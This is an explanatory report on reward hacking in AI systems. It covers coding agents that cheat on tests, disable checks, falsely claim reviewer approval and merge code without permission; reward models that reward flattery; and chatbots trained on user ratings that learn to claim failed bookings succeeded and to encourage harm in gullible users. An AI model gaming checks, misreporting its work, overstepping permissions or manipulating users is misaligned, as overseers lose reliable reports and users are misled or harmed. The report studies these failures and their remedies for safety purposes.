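All these figures come from tests that researchers set up, whereas Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Transluce found severe cases of agents evading oversight and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without permission, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or disabled tests after reasoning that they should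 not. These rates are low compared with the benchmark figures, but they include only severe cases, and a developer who uses an agent many times a day could expect to encounter one before long.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests of hacking skill in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. Every model the institute checked sometimes tried to break the rules. Cursor, a company that makes coding software and trains models on its users' live behaviour, looked more narrowly for models retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. According to Rogero, it had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software problems, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had done this. The studies disagree about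 how cheating changes with capability.

| Source | What counts as cheating | Trend as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing an impossible test | Up, but newer Claude models cheat less than an older one |
| Cursor, as cited by Rogero | Retrieving a known solution | Up, except among GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Down |
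| AISI | Breaking the rules or leaving the task's scope | No clear trend |

Part of the disagreement comes from how cheating is measured. A more capable model is better both at honest work and at finding loopholes. Honest work can't pass an impossible task, so the score there reflects only the model's skill with loopholes. On SpecBench, skill at honest work narrows the gap, because a more capable model writes features that work together. Zhao and colleagues' figure can therefore fall even if the model is just as willing to cheat as its predecessor.

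Agents also cheat more when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and misleading files, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution then took 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The smallest of these increases could be due to chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be. In longer chains of tasks, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check for itself. In AISI's starkest case, the task was impossible because staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to get into the institute's testing systems that it set off a security alert.

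A stronger model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because they are easier for it, then cheat again on harder ones. People give stronger models harder work, so a falling cheating rate on an old benchmark is weak evidence about how often models cheat in use.

The choice of models can also create or hide a trend between capability and cheating. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs and Claude in none. A study would find that cheating rises with capability if its strongest models resembled o3, and that it falls if they resembled Claude Opus 4.5. AISI likewise attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. Capability alone does not eliminate cheating, since METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new model, had the highest detected cheating rate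 of any public model it had tested with the same software.

The most likely difference in training is the amount of reinforcement learning. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that have the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on imitating good examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same pattern.

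### What training on tests reinforces

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a coding agent by reinforcement learning on bugs from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, so the answers were online. The team removed the later versions of the code from each task, along with the links back to GitHub, but as training went on, the agent learned to reconnect to the site and download the fixes.

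The team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and told the agent why. It kept internet access because the agents needed it to install software and read documentation. The team reports that the block effectively eliminated the cheating. Agents trained with it learned to work longer on each problem, and their average number of turns rose from 50 to 130.

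We would expect this if successful cheating reinforces itself. An agent that happens to find a published fix passes every test, including any hidden ones, so training makes it more likely to search for published fixes. But the report gives no cheating rates, and the agents were becoming more capable over the same period, so its evidence doesn't separate a stronger tendency to cheat from a greater ability to do so. Such cheating can also spread into other kinds of misbehaviour, which gives developers a further reason to stop it early.

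An agent trained in this way might learn only a few specific tricks, or it might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart, and neither is easy to distinguish from honest work when the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

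They generated thousands of fictitious documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference. If R₁ is the share of programs with double quotes from the first copy and R₂ the share from the second, the measure is

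gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. This made it impossible to tell which party's preference they were following.

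Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning that produced o3's abilities, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour widened over the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

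Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then was given a task it could finish only by using that tool. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they had described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants finished tasks. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Switching the documents therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and nearly 70 late in training. The late snapshot had broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, which led it to keep the promise far more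 often.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the grader's wishes over its developer's. Further support comes from a test of an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded the model for passing tests until it learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. The documents never mentioned test files, so the model seems to have learned more than how to edit them. For a second model, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

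The evidence still comes mostly from short programming tasks and a single company's training run, and the snapshots are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Training on fictitious documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The method does not show why a model follows the grader. The model could value a high score for its own sake or use one to protect some other aim.

### Telling agents not to cheat, and making it harder

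The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. METR tried several on a task where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. It was 70% when the prompt asked o3 not to reward hack, and also 70% when the prompt said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Each figure is based on 20 runs, so the differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. In BAITBENCH, prompts that stressed the validity of the results lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

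Zhong and colleagues had more success. On the conflicting puzzle tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under a strict one. Under the loosest prompt, the agent had to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so part of this drop reflects a clearer request. Under the strict prompt, the agent was supposed to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the larger software projects, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

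In that study, letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent that must keep submitting code until the tests pass has few options besides cheating when the tests are wrong. The retailer could do the same by letting its coding agent report that a refund rule contradicts its test, and not treating that report as a failure.

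Restricting what agents can access works more reliably than asking them not to cheat. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered performance on the solvable ones, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on the solvable tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited access to other files and checked each step of the work. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. That is a large improvement from ordinary engineering, although the checks can only count the kinds of exploit they were written to find.

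Adding more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. More tests help an agent that could do the job but lacked feedback, whereas an agent that can't build the program properly gets no help from them and may just have more checks to satisfy piecemeal.

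Blocking one way to cheat can also lead an agent to look for another, as the Qwen team found before it improved its block. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving their tests as models improve. When developers catch a model cheating in training, METR recommends that they fix the scoring program, since penalising the model may only teach it to cheat less visibly.

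## Errors in reward models learned from human preferences

A reward model learned from people's judgements can be wrong even when every rater is honest and careful. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained one reward model on 42,537 comparisons and another on about 75,000. On new pairs, the models gave the higher score to the answer people preferred 63% and 69% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from the raters, who typically agree on only 60–75% of pairs (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*).

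### How honest comparisons lead to wrong scores

The simplest cause of error is too little data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Larger datasets still have gaps. Pathmanathan and Huang changed test answers by adding needless text, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. These changes should not affect which answer is better, but they made the reward models pick it less often.

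Disagreement between people causes a different kind of error. Suppose 60% of the retailer's customers prefer a brief reply and 40% prefer a detailed one, and nothing in their messages shows who wants which. The Bradley–Terry model fits a single score gap for everyone, log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. This gap describes the split correctly but ranks the replies wrongly for 40% of customers. Training then exaggerates the split. If the two replies start equally likely and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the odds of a brief reply rise to about 58 to 1, so 98% of replies are brief. More comparisons would not help, because the reward model has already learned the average correctly. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* lists ambiguous preferences as one of three broad sources of failure, alongside misspecified models and misgeneralisation.

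A third cause, noted in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), is that a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. A confident tone and neat formatting, like length, often accompany good answers, so a reward model can learn to favour them for their own sake. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive the compression of many values into one score.

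Writing style can have a large effect on a reward model's scores. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark with hard settings that control for style, where many reward models fell to near-random accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models favour the writing styles of particular families of language models. A policy from a favoured family can therefore get a higher score without giving better answers.

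Clear instructions to the rater do not always prevent a reward model from rewarding sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* used Gemma, a Google language model, as the rater and guided it with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The resulting reward model, which adds up separate scores for different behaviours, still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

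### From a small scoring error to a common behaviour

Suppose a customer asks whether the guarantee covers a kettle they dropped. The assistant can answer honestly that it does not, or flatter the customer by agreeing that such a careful owner must have received a faulty kettle. The two answers start equally likely, and the reward model scores the honest one 0.4 and the flattering one 0.6. By the odds formula for RLHF given earlier, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery, which start at 1, by exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1), or about 7.4. The probability of flattery becomes

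7.4 / (7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.88.

The penalty stops training at the point where the model flatters 88% of customers, with an average score of 0.576 and a penalty of 0.033. Flattering every customer would add 0.024 to the score but 0.037 to the penalty. With a smaller penalty coefficient, the model would learn to flatter more customers.

| Penalty coefficient β | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
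| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% |

Doubling the gap between the scores has the same effect as halving the coefficient. The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters customers. If it had flattered only 10% of them, training with β at 0.1 would have raised that to 45%.

In this example, the reward model ranks the only pair wrongly, so any training against it does harm. Real reward models rank most pairs correctly, and training usually helps at first. Gans constructs a case with three answers. The starting model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model overrates a feature of the poor answer, so it scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively.

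Average quality starts at 0.74. It rises to 0.82 with β at 0.1 and to 0.86 with β at 0.04, mostly because the good answer replaces the mediocre one. It then falls to 0.78 with β at 0.01 and to 0.55 with β at 0.005. As β approaches zero, the assistant gives only the poor answer.

Yet this reward model looks accurate. If raters compared pairs of different answers from the starting model, it would rank about 92% of them correctly, far more than Pathmanathan and Huang's models did. The poor answer is so rare in these pairs that misjudging it hardly affects the error rate, but training makes it common. Low error on the training data therefore does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation, because the optimised policy gives different answers from the ones people compared.

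### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall systematically. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

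One riddle from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was again one that the gold model rated well. Results for single questions were erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

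Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gold score, measured from its starting level, was

- d · (a − b · d) for picking the best of n answers
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. True quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero, at d = a / 2b for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, with answers 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Halving b would double both the distance to this peak and its height.

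Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, the same a worked for every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL divergence. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

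These experiments used GPT-3 models that are now far out of date, and the gold model only stood in for people. Gao and colleagues note that people may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the curves do not capture this error.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Other studies, including one by Coste and colleagues and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), have reproduced the rise and fall with open models. The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline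 and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and no method can reliably choose well among the rest. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting model is at most

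σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence that training allows and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

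To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in the best quality achieved, while a straight line in M explained only about half. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M did nearly as well, so the experiments are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The experiments used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

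Later work also changed how researchers judge reward models. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy in the same training time. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs the scores to differ enough. A reward model that scores the honest answer 0.50 and the flattering one 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but it provides a much weaker training signal. How much the scores vary depends on which answers the starting model tends to give, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

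### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

A case at OpenAI shows how a reward can favour a surface feature that nobody intended to encourage. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the problem in November 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. When staff checked the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still rare enough that the increase did not seem alarming.

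The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. But goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so staff suspected that training was a cause.

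OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were, but a small advantage can have a large effect if training applies it consistently, as the kettle example shows.

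Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The words could increase this way and still be concentrated among Nerdy users. For example, mentions might have tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that changes one can affect the other.

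Reinforcement learning led the models to use creature words more often. Some of their outputs then became examples that models learned to imitate in later training, which made the words even more common. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came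 Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice.

The evidence for the spread is correlational, since OpenAI tracked the two rates over one course of training and did not report repeating it without the Nerdy reward. The company's explanation is still plausible, because the audit singled out that reward and the reused examples account for the goblins in GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not say whether it trained the reward on human comparisons, but the error is the same kind that length and tone cause in learned reward models. Staff could trace this habit by searching for a few unusual words, but if a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, the overconfidence could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

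### Ensembles, penalties and fresh comparisons

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They tried scoring each answer by the models' average score, their lowest score, and their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models score the honest kettle answer 0.4 but score the flattering one 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The average for the flattering answer is still 0.6, so that answer still becomes 88% likely. Using the lowest score, 0.3, reduces this to 27%.

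When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious methods did not. *Scalable Ensembling* achieved similar results to a full ensemble with fewer computing resources, using a single reward model with three separate outputs. An ensemble helps only where its members make different errors. If all five learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, even the lowest score will favour length.

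A stronger KL penalty can also prevent over-optimisation, but it can lower final quality. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent this, and quality fell significantly. With a cautious ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it.

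Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data covers the answers that have become common. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k, if a and b stayed constant. By this formula, the second, third and fourth rounds add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times b · d.

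Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small open models, with a gold model supplying preferences in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest round's. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

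New data can also target known weaknesses. Pathmanathan and Huang used the reward model to generate good answers with low scores and bad answers with high ones, then retrained it on the original data plus these answers, which added about 10%. The new reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings, but not to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test examples, so drops this small could be due to chance.

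Developers can directly correct a bias they know about. In *From Constitutions to Control*, penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between an assistant's ratings of the same text when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to others, and that length corrections are most likely to shift it towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites evidence that two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

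New comparisons are only as accurate as the judgments of the people who make them. In the experiments with gold models, every new label was correct by definition, apart from any noise the researchers added. But if the retailer's customers keep approving the flattering answer about the kettle, each new round of ratings will reinforce the same error in the reward model.

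## Systems that influence or evade the feedback they are trained on

A customer's rating depends on the reply and on how the customer judges it. The retailer's assistant can get a better rating by solving the customer's problem, but also by cheering them up, changing their mind or leaving them with a false idea of what happened. Training uses only the rating, so it doesn't distinguish between these.

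Suppose the payment system fails while the assistant is arranging the kettle refund. When the assistant reports the failure, 20% of customers give a thumbs-up. When it says the money is on its way, 80% do, because they won't find out for days that the claim is false. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the average rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. Training then multiplies the odds of the false reply by exp(0.6 / 0.1), or about 400, according to the odds formula for RLHF with β at 0.1. This can happen without the developers anticipating it, the customers rating dishonestly, or the assistant planning to deceive anyone. The assistant only has to make the false claim occasionally at the start for training to reinforce it.

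### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Models acquire part of their sycophancy before they are trained with human approval, although many researchers blame it on that training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from those trained only to predict text to the released chatbots. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

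A user's claim changes a model's answer only if it shifts the model by more than its initial lead for that answer. Suppose a model gives its own answer 70% and option B 10%. Its lead is log(70/10), about 1.9. If the user's claim changes the probabilities to 40% and 35%, the lead falls to 0.1, a shift of 1.8, and the model barely keeps its answer. A model that started at 95% and 1% would have a lead of 4.6 and would easily keep its answer after the same shift. A low rate of changed answers can therefore come from high initial confidence alone, even when users' claims shift the model's probabilities.

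Every model trained only to predict text shifted towards claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models much less easily swayed by such claims, but it also taught them to abandon their answers when a user objected. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while the released chatbots dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held with little confidence. When the user's second message named a wrong alternative, models with later training adopted it in 61–100% of the cases they had got right, whereas the same sentence placed before the question changed 12–52% of their answers.

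Approval does not fully explain this either. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example answers gave way most, and preference tuning then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every training stage. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's large chatbots, but the results make it unlikely that removing preference tuning would eliminate sycophancy.

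*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction for the sycophancy that preference tuning adds. The method selects the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that uncorrected tuning would produce, while requiring that it agree with users no more than the model did before tuning. Any sycophancy the model already had would remain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

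OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

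A made-up example shows how giving a useful signal more weight can increase flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.58 to 0.50. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56. With β at 0.1 and replies that start equally common, moving from 20% to 40% raises flattery from 31% of replies to 60%, although neither signal has become less accurate.

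OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed to the problem is unknown.

The results of OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

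Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It chose to launch, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Staff watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. They began the rollback the next day, 28 April. The company then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

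### Training on simulated users' approval

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what could happen if such training continued. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single ratings, not paired comparisons. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

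In one of the experiment's four settings, users wanted a chatbot therapist to encourage behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to do so. In another, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and then gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

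The fourth setting resembles the failed refund. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In all four settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, though the original chatbot had behaved well almost everywhere.

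In these experiments, every user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. It recognised the gameable users from background details, such as heavy reliance on the chatbot. The effect also appeared when these users were not explicitly described as gullible.

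A policy can increase its average reward by giving harmful replies to the 2% of users who are gameable, even if the other 98% would rate those replies poorly, because it can give different replies to different people. Suppose a harmful reply earns 0.9 from gameable users and 0.1 from others, while good advice earns 0.3 and 0.8. Harmful replies for everyone would earn 0.116 on average, and good advice for everyone would earn 0.790. Harmful replies for the gameable users and good advice for the rest would earn the most, 0.802. A manager watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the gain of 0.012 over good advice for everyone.

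Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, which did little to reduce the harm even when these made up 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter did not catch.

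Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2% of users were gameable, they matched the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also let one of the trained chatbots write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often endorsed manipulating the user for that purpose. Its training had not used any such reasoning, and the reasoning may not show how it actually arrived at its replies. Still, the result suggests that a developer reading the chatbot's explanations could find a caring motive in them.

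### Larger models did less harm in one setting and more in two

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Another language model scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers compared the scores for the two kinds of user to distinguish targeting of gameable users from general bad behaviour.

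Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (rank correlation between size and targeting of −0.84), but more when giving advice on harmful actions (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). In therapy, larger models still earned high ratings, but did so with safe replies. For example, asking the user a question tended to raise the rating without encouraging anything harmful.

To find out why the direction changed, the researchers altered the action-advice setting step by step. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also explicitly described the vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting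 and exploiting a tone that suggests the user wants approval.

In the therapy setting, safety training rather than size protected the models. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no such training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. The researchers also could not tell in advance which models would go wrong. Three Qwen chatbots showed no sign of targeting when therapy training began, but the one with 4 billion parameters later became worse than two smaller Qwen models. The other two, both larger, did not.

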